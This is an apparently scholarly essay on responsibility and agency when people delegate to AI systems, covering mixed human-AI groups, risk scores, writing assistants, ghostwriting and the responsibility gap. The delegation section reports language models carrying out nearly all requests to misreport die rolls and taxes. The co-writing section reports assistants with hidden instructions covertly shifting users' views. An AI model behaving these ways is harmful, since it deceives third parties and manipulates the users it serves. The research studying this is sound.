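If present machines can't answer for what they do, adding a person might supply what they lack. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, examines this possibility for organisations. He starts from a British scandal in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. Many people made mistakes, but some of them made only a small contribution, worked under pressure, or understood only part of the situation. Storrs-Fox thinks that individual shares of blame may not add up to the wrong, and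 that only the British state was fully culpable for it. He expects that AI systems will soon fill many roles in such organisations, and argues roughly as follows:

1. An agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters.
2. It is culpable for a particular act only if it had the capacity to bring that grasp to bear on that act.
3. In a group of humans and AI systems, only the humans have such a grasp.
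4. So the group is culpable for an act only if humans play an appropriate part in bringing it about.

The first premise explains why we don't blame a dog for dirtying the carpet. A company of humans is different because its members can recognise that cutting corners was wrong, and the company can act on this by hiring more experienced safety inspectors. The third premise concerns present and near-future systems, so List could accept it for now.

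The argument applies only to group agents. The traveller and her software probably don't form a group agent, so considering them together doesn't add a third party who could answer for the stopover. She can explain why she wanted a cheap flight and why she wrote "sensible", but she can't give the software's reason for choosing that flight over the others, if it had one.

Storrs-Fox argues against simply blaming the human members of a mixed organisation as a group of their own, because in many cases they don't form a group agent. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, aren't a group agent, because they have no goals as a group and are coordinated only as part of the company. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI systems wouldn't make the left-handed ones a group agent.

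The reply works well for a firm whose few remaining employees each look after a separate piece of software and never meet, but less well for one with a human board and an artificial workforce, since the board has meetings, goals and decisions of its own. But the board's decisions are only part of what the firm does, so blaming the board for a bad policy doesn't settle whether the firm is culpable for a particular act under it.

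### Four hundred decisions a day

Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing 400 claims a day, and an employee has to confirm each refusal. Reading a file properly takes her ten minutes, so in an eight-hour day without breaks she can read at most 48 and has to confirm the other 352 unread.

The capacity that matters for blame must include some way of telling which decisions need attention. Suppose one of the unread refusals turns out to be badly wrong. The insurer seems to satisfy the second premise, because she knows it is wrong to refuse a sick man's valid claim, and nothing stopped her from opening his file. But she couldn't have opened every file, and if his looked like all the others on her screen, she had no reason to choose it. Similarly, we wouldn't blame a man for failing to open a locked safe if he didn't know the combination, even though he is able to dial the right numbers.

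She can do more good if she picks her 48 files at random. If 20 of the 400 refusals are wrong, she will find only two or three on an average day, but the chance that she finds at least one is over 90 per cent. After a week she will have a fair idea of how often the software goes wrong. If she can suspend it or get its rules changed, human moral judgement bears on the insurer's *practice* of refusing claims, though it doesn't reach most of the individual refusals. If she can only click "confirm" or "reject", her discovery changes very little.

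In his post, Storrs-Fox leaves the details for later, including which roles humans need to fill. His undated list of *Peer-Reviewed Publications* includes a paper on group agency and AI, listed as under revision.

His second premise also has the awkward consequence that the insurer might not be culpable for any of the refusals if it dismissed the employee and let the software refuse claims by itself. A company could then escape some blame by getting rid of the people who might have objected. Storrs-Fox recognises that mixed groups may often not be culpable however badly they act, and he treats this as a reason for regulators to require humans in the right places.

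Piovarchy's account, which predates Storrs-Fox's post, would avoid the consequence by rejecting the premises behind it. He imagines a company, ACME, whose constitution forbids it to consider any reason that favours the environment over profit. It destroys a forest and pollutes the local water. ACME can't take the villagers' interests into account, but this hardly seems to excuse it, and the villagers may well blame it for that inability. Piovarchy defends an *attributionist* theory, on which an agent is blameworthy if its act reflects an objectionable judgement about what counts as a reason. A company that didn't know a chemical it released was poisonous would still have an excuse, because its act wouldn't reflect such a judgement. On this theory, the claimant can blame the insurer for acting as if his illness weren't worth ten minutes of anyone's time.

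A defender of Storrs-Fox could trace the blame to the managers' decision to remove the employee, which humans did consider. Piovarchy objects that tracing can assign too much blame. Tracing seems to imply that someone who tries heroin once, knowing the risk, is fully blameworthy for every wrong she does as an addict. It also seems to mistake the villagers' complaint, which is about the loss of their forest, not an earlier failure to draft a better constitution. The objection is weaker in the insurer's case, because a manager who removes the only check on 400 refusals a day can easily foresee that some of them will be wrong.

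Attributionism faces its own difficulty here, because if an agent can be blameworthy without any grasp of morality, it is harder to excuse the software. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that AI systems can be blameworthy, based on *quality of will*, which is roughly how much regard an agent shows for others. Altehenger and Menges (2024) add that blaming AI systems can serve many of the functions of blaming people, and that this gives us some reason to do it. But as List says in a related context, the usefulness of holding something responsible doesn't show that it is the right sort of thing to hold responsible. A hurricane is not to blame for the enormous damage it may do, even when hardly any person is to blame either.

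### When a machine's output becomes a norm

The insurer's employee is supposed to judge what the software produces, but people also let a machine's output set the standard for their own conduct. Suppose hospital software estimates that a man who looks well has a 12 per cent risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the hospital's rule is to treat everyone above 10 per cent. The clinician would otherwise have sent him home, but she feels bound to start antibiotics.

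In *Artificial Intelligence and Quasi-Normativity*, Redaelli discusses Fourneret and Yvert's 2020 account of such cases. They use *digital normativity* to mean the power of algorithms to set standards that people come to accept as normal, and distinguish three forms. An algorithm can standardise how people see a problem, so that "at risk" comes to mean "above 10 per cent". It can standardise people themselves, by recommending what they should do based on past behaviour without considering why they behaved that way. And it can predict so well that people adapt to it even when they can't tell how it reached its result.

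The process can reinforce itself, because people's responses to recommendations become data for later ones. If clinicians treat everyone above 10 per cent and the hospital retrains the software on their decisions, the records will seem to show that experts agree with the software.

Fourneret and Yvert worry about what this does to *subjectivation*, the process by which someone becomes a subject who is free and responsible for what she does. A clinician who always follows the score may stop thinking of treatment as something she decides. They mention only in passing that people can always resist.

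Redaelli builds his correction on this point. He follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a desire or demand gives a person a reason only if she can endorse it on reflection. He therefore calls the score's demand *quasi-normative*. It already pushes the clinician in one direction, since sending the man home now means overriding a warning, but it becomes fully binding only if she approves it. Similarly, he argues that a pregnancy ultrasound that reveals a serious illness pushes the parents towards a decision but doesn't compel them to end the pregnancy.

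A simple calculation supports Redaelli's claim that such norms don't come from the technology alone. The 12 per cent figure is a prediction, which doesn't by itself determine what to do. If missing a case of sepsis is nine times as bad as giving antibiotics needlessly, treatment is the better choice whenever the risk is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If this patient has reacted badly to antibiotics before, missing a case might be only four times as bad, which raises the threshold to 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent, and the same score favours sending him home. Someone at the hospital had to choose the ratio of nine, so the clinician can accept the software's prediction and still ask that person to justify the threshold.

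It is less clear that her approval makes the norm binding. The hospital's rule applies to her before she has thought about it, just as a speed limit applies to a driver who considers it absurd. If she ignores the rule, her colleagues can ask her why. Redaelli could reply that Korsgaard is concerned with moral authority, which a hospital can't create by issuing a rule. In that case, a clinician who follows the rule may still have to answer to the patient, even though her colleagues could hold her to account for breaking it.

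Approval still matters to the kind of answer she can give. Suppose she has compared the score with her own judgement over several hundred patients and found that it misses fewer cases without causing more needless treatment. She then has a good reason to follow it even when a patient looks well to her, and "the score was 12 per cent" is a real answer when she is asked why she treated him. A colleague who follows the score only to avoid filling in an override form can say the same thing, but it isn't her reason for acting.

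## What experiments show about acting through machines

A clinician who follows a risk score only to avoid filling in a form may believe she made up her own mind about the patient. Experiments can compare what people believe about their part in a result with what they did. Most use small tasks, such as pressing a key or reporting the roll of a die, so researchers can control what the machine contributes.

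### The feeling of having done it

The *sense of agency* is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists can ask people about it directly, but they also use an indirect measure called *intentional binding*, which Patrick Haggard and his colleagues reported in 2002. When someone presses a button on purpose and this causes a beep, she tends to judge the press and the beep as closer together in time than they really were. If her movement was involuntary, the effect reverses.

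*Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013) describes two experiments that Coyle and his co-authors had published a year earlier. In one, 19 people caused a beep by pressing a key or by tapping their own arm. The beep always came 250 milliseconds later, but on average people judged the interval to be about 207 milliseconds with the key and 141 with the arm. Coyle takes the shorter estimates for the arm as evidence that people feel more in control when they use their skin as the input device. The key and the arm controlled the beep equally well, so the feeling of control can vary without any change in actual control.

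In the other experiment, people used a mouse to hit targets on a screen while software helped by pulling the cursor toward the targets. There were four levels of help, ranging from none to very obvious. People kept their sense of agency up to a point, but with more help it declined, even though the computer had correctly identified their target and helped them hit it. Coyle thinks there may be a tipping point for assisted input in general, but says this needs more replication. Software can still carry out a person's intention when she loses the sense of agency. If it steers a robot arm to the cup she wanted, it has done what she intended, even if she didn't feel that she was moving the arm.

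In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied instructions instead of movements. They recruited 50 people for an online game and analysed results from 47. A player pressed the left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and a moment later a ghost moved that way and won or lost ten points. In other rounds the player could only press the space bar, and the computer chose the direction at random.

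Players judged the interval between their key press and the voice to be about 42 milliseconds shorter than its length would predict. They judged the interval between the voice and the ghost's movement to be about 31 milliseconds longer, but that difference could have been due to chance. Didion and her co-authors conclude that players felt they had caused the computer's command but not the final outcome. An earlier experiment of theirs, with 36 people and a less meaningful task, gave a similar result. So did a study by Roland Pfister and colleagues in which a human carried out the command.

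The conclusion that players felt no agency over the ghost may be a little too strong. The researchers compared each estimate with a regression line, which predicts how far people misjudge an interval of a given length. Errors measured this way normally average out to zero over an experiment, so if some estimates come out too short, others have to come out too long. They report that the raw errors showed a similar pattern. Still, the results better support the weaker claim that players felt less agency over the ghost than over the voice.

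Didion and colleagues also asked players directly how far they had caused the ghost to move. Players mostly said they had caused it when they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they hadn't when they had pressed the space bar. Their estimates of the intervals did not reliably differ between these cases. The explicit judgements therefore followed the players' actual control over the direction, but the feeling of agency, as far as binding measures it, did not.

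By this pattern, the traveller would probably say that she caused the flight to go to Lisbon, because she specified the destination, but that she didn't cause the stopover. She would be right about the destination, and her view of the stopover would at least be reasonable.

People can also feel that they control an action when they don't. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Wegner and others in which a participant stood with her arms at her sides while someone behind her reached forward through the sleeves of her smock. Participants reported some sense of control over these arms, particularly when they heard instructions for each movement in advance. So neither a feeling of agency nor its absence proves who acted. The player with the smart tennis racket could feel that she had placed the ball in the corner for much the same reason that Wegner's participants felt some control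 over another person's arms.

People who act together can also show binding. In a study by Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall, one person pressed a button to start a tone and another joined in as quickly as possible. Only the first person claimed to have caused the tone, but both showed binding, which Obhi and Hall interpret as the two forming a "we". They didn't find the same effect when the partner was a computer. This suggests that people don't readily feel that they and a computer are doing something together. It leaves open whether they can share an intention with one, since none of the leading accounts of shared intention requires this feeling.

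### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The computer in Didion's game followed a script, and when a player had chosen a direction, it only repeated her choice. A writing assistant based on a language model adds content of its own. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant that suggested continuations whenever they paused. It ran on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad.

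People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted less than the writing did, but the shift was statistically reliable in both directions.

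The fastest writers were the most affected, so part of the effect came from people rushing through a paid task and accepting whatever the assistant suggested. But participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the assistant still influenced people who spent four to six minutes on a post of about five sentences. Few participants were aware of the influence. Even when the assistant's suggestions contradicted their opinion, more than half called them balanced and reasonable, and only about a fifth thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

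Jakesch and colleagues didn't measure opinions before the task, because they worried that people would then feel committed to what they had said. They also had no group that only read the arguments, so the survey result might have come from the information rather than the writing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and others from the same team, dealt with both problems in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, gives the details of the version published in *Science Advances*.

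In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant's suggestions favoured it ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words. The effect was weaker in another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. So the information alone can't explain the shift, and encountering the arguments mid-sentence while writing seems to matter.

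In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for convicted felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Assisted participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's, while the unassisted group's did not change. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Dolan notes, however, that the study measured only short-term effects, and nobody knows how long the shift lasts.

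### Changing the topic

Someone can come to think slightly better of standardised tests without intending to do anything about them. But people write posts on purpose, often with a plan, so one can ask what happened to the plan. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written with a similar assistant, replaying each session and pausing it to ask what the person had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded.

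Many of the writers stopped working out their own views and began judging whether they agreed with the assistant's suggestions. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted the assistant's critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong!" Another said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. Two eventually trusted the assistant enough to accept sentences before they had finished reading them.

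Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. Two people who disagreed with the assistant argued against it, and so wrote about the topic it had raised. Yet the writers felt firmly in control, because they could reject or edit anything. One said that turning down some suggestions showed they hadn't been influenced at all. Bhat and colleagues point out that the writers had no control over which ideas they were shown to choose from.

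In the recorded sessions, topics that appeared more often in the suggestions also appeared more often in the finished posts, even after the researchers allowed for text that people had accepted directly. The influence could partly run the other way, since an assistant that continues a paragraph about bullying will suggest more about bullying. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, so at least some of the influence must have come from the machine. On average, people took about 31 per cent of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5 per cent sooner.

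In terms of the five kinds of help, the assistant seemed to be filling in details when it was often suggesting a new aim. The writer who turned from benefits to harms had a reason to, wrote the post intentionally and was answerable for it. But the assistant raised those harms because researchers had told it to argue for one side, much like the smart glasses with their sponsored wine. The episode still fits the definition of midtention. This gives some support to the earlier worry that a sense of authorship is too weak a test of whether a machine has extended someone's intention.

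### Signing a postcard one didn't write

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people instead left the whole text to GPT-3, which wrote personal messages such as postcards. Participants generally didn't regard themselves as the owners or authors of the results, but they tended not to mention the AI when saying publicly who had written them. Draxler and colleagues call this the *AI ghostwriter effect*.

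Matching the text to a person's own style did not change the effect, but having more influence over the text made people feel more strongly that it was theirs. This fits the contrast with Bhat's writers, who typed most of their posts themselves. Bhat's results also suggest that people may feel they own a text whose main ideas came from elsewhere if they judge their influence by how much they typed or how many suggestions they rejected.

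The ghostwriter effect may sometimes be plain dishonesty, but signing a text doesn't always mean claiming to have written it. Someone who signs a postcard "love, Anna" may be claiming to have composed it, or may only be telling her grandmother that the greeting comes from her and that she stands by it. In Brandom's terms, she takes on the commitment, whoever wrote the words. People have long accepted this from politicians with speechwriters. The reluctance to credit a ghostwriter also isn't specific to machines. In the second study, the gap between felt ownership and declared authorship was larger when participants believed that the ghostwriter was human, and they justified themselves in similar ways in both cases.

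### Handing over the dice

The postcard writers read what they signed, whereas a person who delegates gives an instruction and lets someone or something else act on it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments, in four main studies, on whether people who delegate ask for things they wouldn't do themselves.

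The first two studies used a standard test of honesty. Participants all saw the same ten die rolls and reported each result, earning one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them. The table's honesty figures for the three kinds of delegation are approximate.

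| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | reported each roll herself | 95% |
| Explicit rules | stated what the program should report for each of the six numbers | 75% |
| Examples | chose one of three sets of earlier reports (honest, partly dishonest, or all sixes) to train the program | 50% |
| Broad goal | set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% |

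The second study had 801 participants, and those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they had, and their results were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to mention it and can tell herself or others that she didn't ask for it.

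Some of the difference may come from how the researchers counted. Any setting except full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, so a person who set the dial at random would count as honest only one time in seven (about 14 per cent). Many people also avoid the extreme end of any scale. But Köbis and colleagues report that their main findings held when they compared the numbers participants reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. Changing the labels on the dial made no difference either. The direction of the effect looks reliable, but the effect is probably smaller than the 15 per cent figure suggests.

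Vagueness can't explain why honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote explicit rules, a drop the researchers hadn't expected. Apparently, letting a machine do the reporting makes some people less honest even if they have to tell it exactly what to report.

The people who chose "maximize profit" could earn more than 35 cents from those rolls only by misreporting them, as anyone who thought for a moment could see. Because misreporting was a necessary means to the profit, Ward and colleagues' definition counts it as intended. Only the wording of the instruction was vague. On a generous reading, these people intended to make money and left the method open, as the traveller left open the choice of flight, but the traveller had many ways of getting to Lisbon for under €300. A person who turned the dial without thinking about what it involved has a better excuse, although one might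 ask why she didn't think about it.

This suggests that two kinds of vague instruction can be told apart by how people react to being asked what they mean. People who are vague because they haven't decided would be glad to answer a question about stopovers, while people who are vague because deciding would be uncomfortable would rather the machine didn't ask. If a program asked the second group "Shall I report a 6 when the die shows a 1?", they would have to either drop the plan or take responsibility for it. Asking this goes beyond what an assistance game requires, because the machine in such a game asks only when it is unsure what the person wants.

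### When the machine does as it is told

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. Only about a quarter described their instructions as asking for cheating, close to the figure for explicit rules, though independent readers put the share at 40 per cent. A text box lets people be as vague as they like, so if vagueness alone encouraged cheating, one would expect a higher figure. Perhaps the dial also encouraged cheating by presenting "maximize profit" as one of the normal options. People did not ask for significantly more cheating from the machine than from the human.

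The researchers paid 975 people to act as agents and rewarded them for following instructions. Of those told to cheat fully, about half refused and reported honestly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may behave differently.

Warnings helped somewhat. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness had a limited effect on the newer models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, which the researchers added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best. This approach is awkward in practice because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it.

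The fourth study used a tax task instead of the dice task. People earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross as tax. On average, those who delegated to a machine intended it to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, and those who delegated to a person intended 85 per cent. The models complied with roughly 60 per cent of the requests for full cheating, which was less than in the dice task but more than human agents, who complied with about 25 to 40 per cent across both tasks.

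The language models were better agents than the humans who refused, if the standard is carrying out a person's intention. But that is not the only standard that matters. Human agents bring their own norms to the job, and sometimes only those norms keep a dishonest instruction from being carried out.

Other research on delegation is more mixed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that handing over a decision can make people more cooperative, though it also cites a finding by Alain Cohn and others that people cheat about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants treated others about equally well whether those others had chosen to let a language model decide for them or the model had taken over at random. This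 doesn't contradict Köbis and colleagues, who studied what people ask a machine to do for them, not how people respond to someone else's delegation.

### How observers divide the blame

When a delegated task goes wrong, outsiders also judge who is to blame. In a 2020 paper, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and co-authors asked people about imaginary accidents in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. If a human and a machine had both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

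A 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, reports two experiments with 780 people about a medical case in which triage software mistakenly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the software, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

In some versions the nurse had to authorise every decision, in others she intervened only when necessary, and in others the software ran without her. People judged the first two arrangements almost identically. When the software ran alone, ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board changed, by far the most for the nurse, presumably because she no longer had any part in the decision. Ratings of the software hardly changed. If this holds more widely, people would blame the insurance employee who had to confirm 400 refusals a day about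 as much as one who only had to step in when something looked wrong.

The second experiment also varied whether the software responded to the considerations people find morally decisive, and whether its behaviour could be traced to someone who understood its abilities and limits. These changes affected how people judged the IT staff and the board, but not how they judged the nurse or the software. The effects were statistically reliable but fairly modest, accounting for roughly 2 and 3 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained. People seem to blame managers and designers for a badly designed system without blaming its operator any less.

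These studies measure opinions about imaginary cases, and most people can be wrong about who is to blame. The studies are still relevant to answerability in practice, because a nurse whom everyone blames will have to explain herself, whether or not she could have prevented the death.

### How developers describe their part

Software developers who work with coding agents mostly consider themselves accountable. Ververs and colleagues found this in the writings of four early adopters, Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison, and again in their 2026 survey. They divided the work that the four describe into forming an intent, turning it into a design, and evaluating the result.

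The agents even helped developers form their intentions. Developers used them to trace how existing code works and to build several prototypes quickly, then picked the most promising. A developer who works this way may start with only a general aim and discover what she wants by looking at what the agent has made. In Pacherie's terms, she has a distal intention from the start, and the agent helps supply the options from which she forms a more specific one. She still makes the decision, but it depends on which prototypes she sees.

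The developers in the survey had different ideas of what "collaboration" with an agent meant. Most who answered the question divided the work into steps for the human, steps for the agent and steps for both. Some considered the whole process collaborative, and some kept certain tasks for themselves just because they enjoyed or preferred doing them.

Stating their purpose before the agent starts may protect the developers from being influenced as Bhat's writers were. The writers often saw a suggestion within a second or two of pausing, before they had finished thinking. But the evidence from the four early adopters consists mainly of their own accounts, and Bhat's writers also sincerely reported being in control. Researchers could show how far the writers' topics had shifted only by recording the assistant's suggestions and comparing the writers with a group that wrote without it. Nobody has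 yet made the same comparison for these developers' intentions, which would require recording what they planned before the agent showed them anything.

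## Who is responsible for a delegated decision

Suppose the traveller's night flight landed too late for a meeting, and she lost a client. When she complains, the firm that sells the booking software says that nobody there chose the flight or even saw it. The firm that trained the software's language model says it knew nothing about her. Both add that she could have asked for a direct flight, and she replies that she asked for a sensible one. The experiments on blame suggest that onlookers would still blame someone, but they don't show whether that blame would be justified.

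### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with learning machines all these excuses can be good at the same time. He starts with things that don't learn. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The difference lies in the operating manual, which for a candle is just common knowledge. From it the user knows what the device will do, and this gives her control. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine whose behaviour keeps changing as it learns. The argument then runs:

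1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee what it would do.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't foresee or control its particular acts.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for those acts.

Matthias defends only the claims about people. The claim about the machine needs separate support, such as Keshet's argument that language models can't take on commitments. List thinks engineers could one day build a responsible machine, but no booking software on sale today clearly meets his conditions.

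In one of Matthias's examples, a vehicle on Mars photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, though the operator never directed it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the choice of route depended on pictures taken after the landing. In another example, a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The system has to learn while in use, because a conference on one floor can change the traffic for a week. Matthias regards its errors as a precondition of learning, not as a flaw in the product, because it learns by trial and error.

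However, a responsibility gap exists only if nobody is responsible for a harm and someone *ought* to be. Matthias also imagines a Mars vehicle that a technician steers from Earth. It falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is responsible, society bears the cost, and few people would find this troubling. The four steps don't show that anyone ought to be responsible. It is easier to believe that someone ought to be when an autonomous weapon kills a child than when a lift is slow.

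### Taking a known risk

The demand for foresight is ambiguous, because people can foresee a kind of act without foreseeing any particular one. Suppose the software makes 10,000 bookings a day and one in 500 is bad by the customer's own standard. The firm can't tell which bookings will be bad, but it can expect about 20 a day, and the chance of a day with none is roughly one in 500 million. Not knowing which bookings will be bad doesn't excuse the firm, just as not knowing whom he will hit doesn't excuse a drunk driver.

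Matthias anticipates this reply. He says that a statistic about how well most lifts work doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible for one. In a note he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but he calls this a different point. The two points are closer than he suggests. We blame the drunk driver for the death as well as for the drinking, because the drinking was wrong due to the danger of killing someone.

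The comparison holds only if taking the risk was wrong. Matthias describes a program that looks for cancer cells where no experienced pathologist is available. Its makers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. If a false alarm frightens a healthy patient, the makers may have done nothing wrong, and society may have been right to accept the risk for the benefits.

We can estimate which risks were worth taking with the booking software. Suppose that showing customers the flight and waiting for them to confirm takes ten seconds and would prevent 15 of the 20 bad bookings. Over 10,000 bookings, this adds up to about 28 hours of customers' time, or just under two hours for each bad trip avoided. Most people would give up two hours to avoid losing a client. If the firm left out this step because the product felt faster without it, it is responsible for those 15 bookings, even though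 it couldn't have predicted which ones they would be. The other five may be nobody's fault. The traveller's booking was among the 15, because she would have noticed the stopover.

### Using an instrument

One can also deny that the makers and users lack control. A man who fires a shotgun into a crowd can't determine where each pellet goes, but he is still responsible for the people he hits. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) makes a similar point about someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the method is random, so she has to accept that others will hold her accountable for the outcome.

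The traveller has a better excuse than the coin-tosser, who picked both possible outcomes herself and knows how likely each one is. The traveller knew only that the software would buy some flight to Lisbon for under €300. If it had already sent her on two long stopovers that year, she accepted the risk of another. If its advertisement promised the trip she would have picked herself, she had some reason to expect better, and the firm has less of an excuse.

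The firm chose what to reward, when to let the software pay, and what to tell customers. It controlled the range of things the software could do, but not the choice within that range. This kind of control is enough to make people responsible for dogs and fireworks. But the degree of control varies. A firm that sells software able to do almost anything on a computer has much less control over that range than one whose software can only buy airline tickets.

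### Answering for harm without being at fault

No reasonable precaution would have prevented the remaining five bad bookings. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that many people are responsible in such cases, so the problem is an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. By responsibility he means answerability, not blame, and he holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

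Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but if he told the parents that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him, most people would be appalled. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed. He still has this duty if he can prove that he took care, though the proof protects him from blame.

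Kiener supports the idea with a point about reasons from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who has good reason to take the children to the beach today, but can't, still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. In the same way, once the driver has had an accident, his obligation to guard against accidents becomes an obligation towards the family.

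Responsibility for a driverless lorry's decisions might fall on all of its engineers, its testers, the people who checked that it met the regulations, the designers of its warning signals and its user. Kiener accepts that this is hard to handle in practice. If 40 people each owe the family an explanation, each can easily leave it to the others.

David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, argues that even the original driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement. But Shoemaker could agree that the driver ought to speak to the parents, so part of the dispute is about what to call the driver's duty.

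A more serious difficulty is that someone at the booking firm may be unable to explain why the software picked that flight, even though she can explain why the firm let it pay without asking. Kiener says that answering doesn't require a detailed report and that an acknowledgement or apology is sometimes enough. This suits the lorry driver, who made no choice that the parents need explained. But the traveller wants to know why the software chose that flight, and there may be nobody who can tell her.

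Kiener (2025) also argues that people can *take* responsibility voluntarily, somewhat as they take on an obligation by making a promise. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior military commander should accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command. Kiener objects that if she was careful, blaming her would be inappropriate whatever she had agreed to, and if she was careless, she is to blame anyway. But she can make herself answerable, even after the event, because someone can owe an explanation, an apology or better precautions without having been at fault. Only people who had something to do with the machine can do this, since an apology from a passer-by would be no use to the traveller.

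Because the step is voluntary, nobody might take it. Kiener therefore suggests making it a condition of holding certain positions. A firm might have to name someone to answer for the software's purchases before it can sell the product. That person could tell the traveller something useful only if she knew enough about the software.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent gaps from arising. They took up the problem because many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that select their own targets, but nobody had worked out in detail what this meant. They build on a theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people are responsible for what they do if it results from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop someone from responding to reasons, while a brainwashed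 person may respond to reasons that aren't hers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process and propose two necessary conditions for human control:

- *Tracking:* the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts, so that it would act differently if these were different.
- *Tracing:* at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects.

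They illustrate tracking with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Good results are therefore poor evidence of tracking unless we know what would have happened in other circumstances.

So we need to know which flight the software would have bought if the traveller's reasons had been different. Suppose it could read her calendar. If it would have bought the same ticket whether or not she had a meeting in the morning, it was tracking the price rather than her reasons. Low prices may have accompanied sensible trips in its training data, much as snow can accompany wolves in the photographs used to train an image classifier. But if she had left the meeting out of her calendar, and the software would have chosen a daytime flight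 had it been there, then the software was responsive to her reasons and lacked a fact. In that case she has little reason to complain that nobody was in control.

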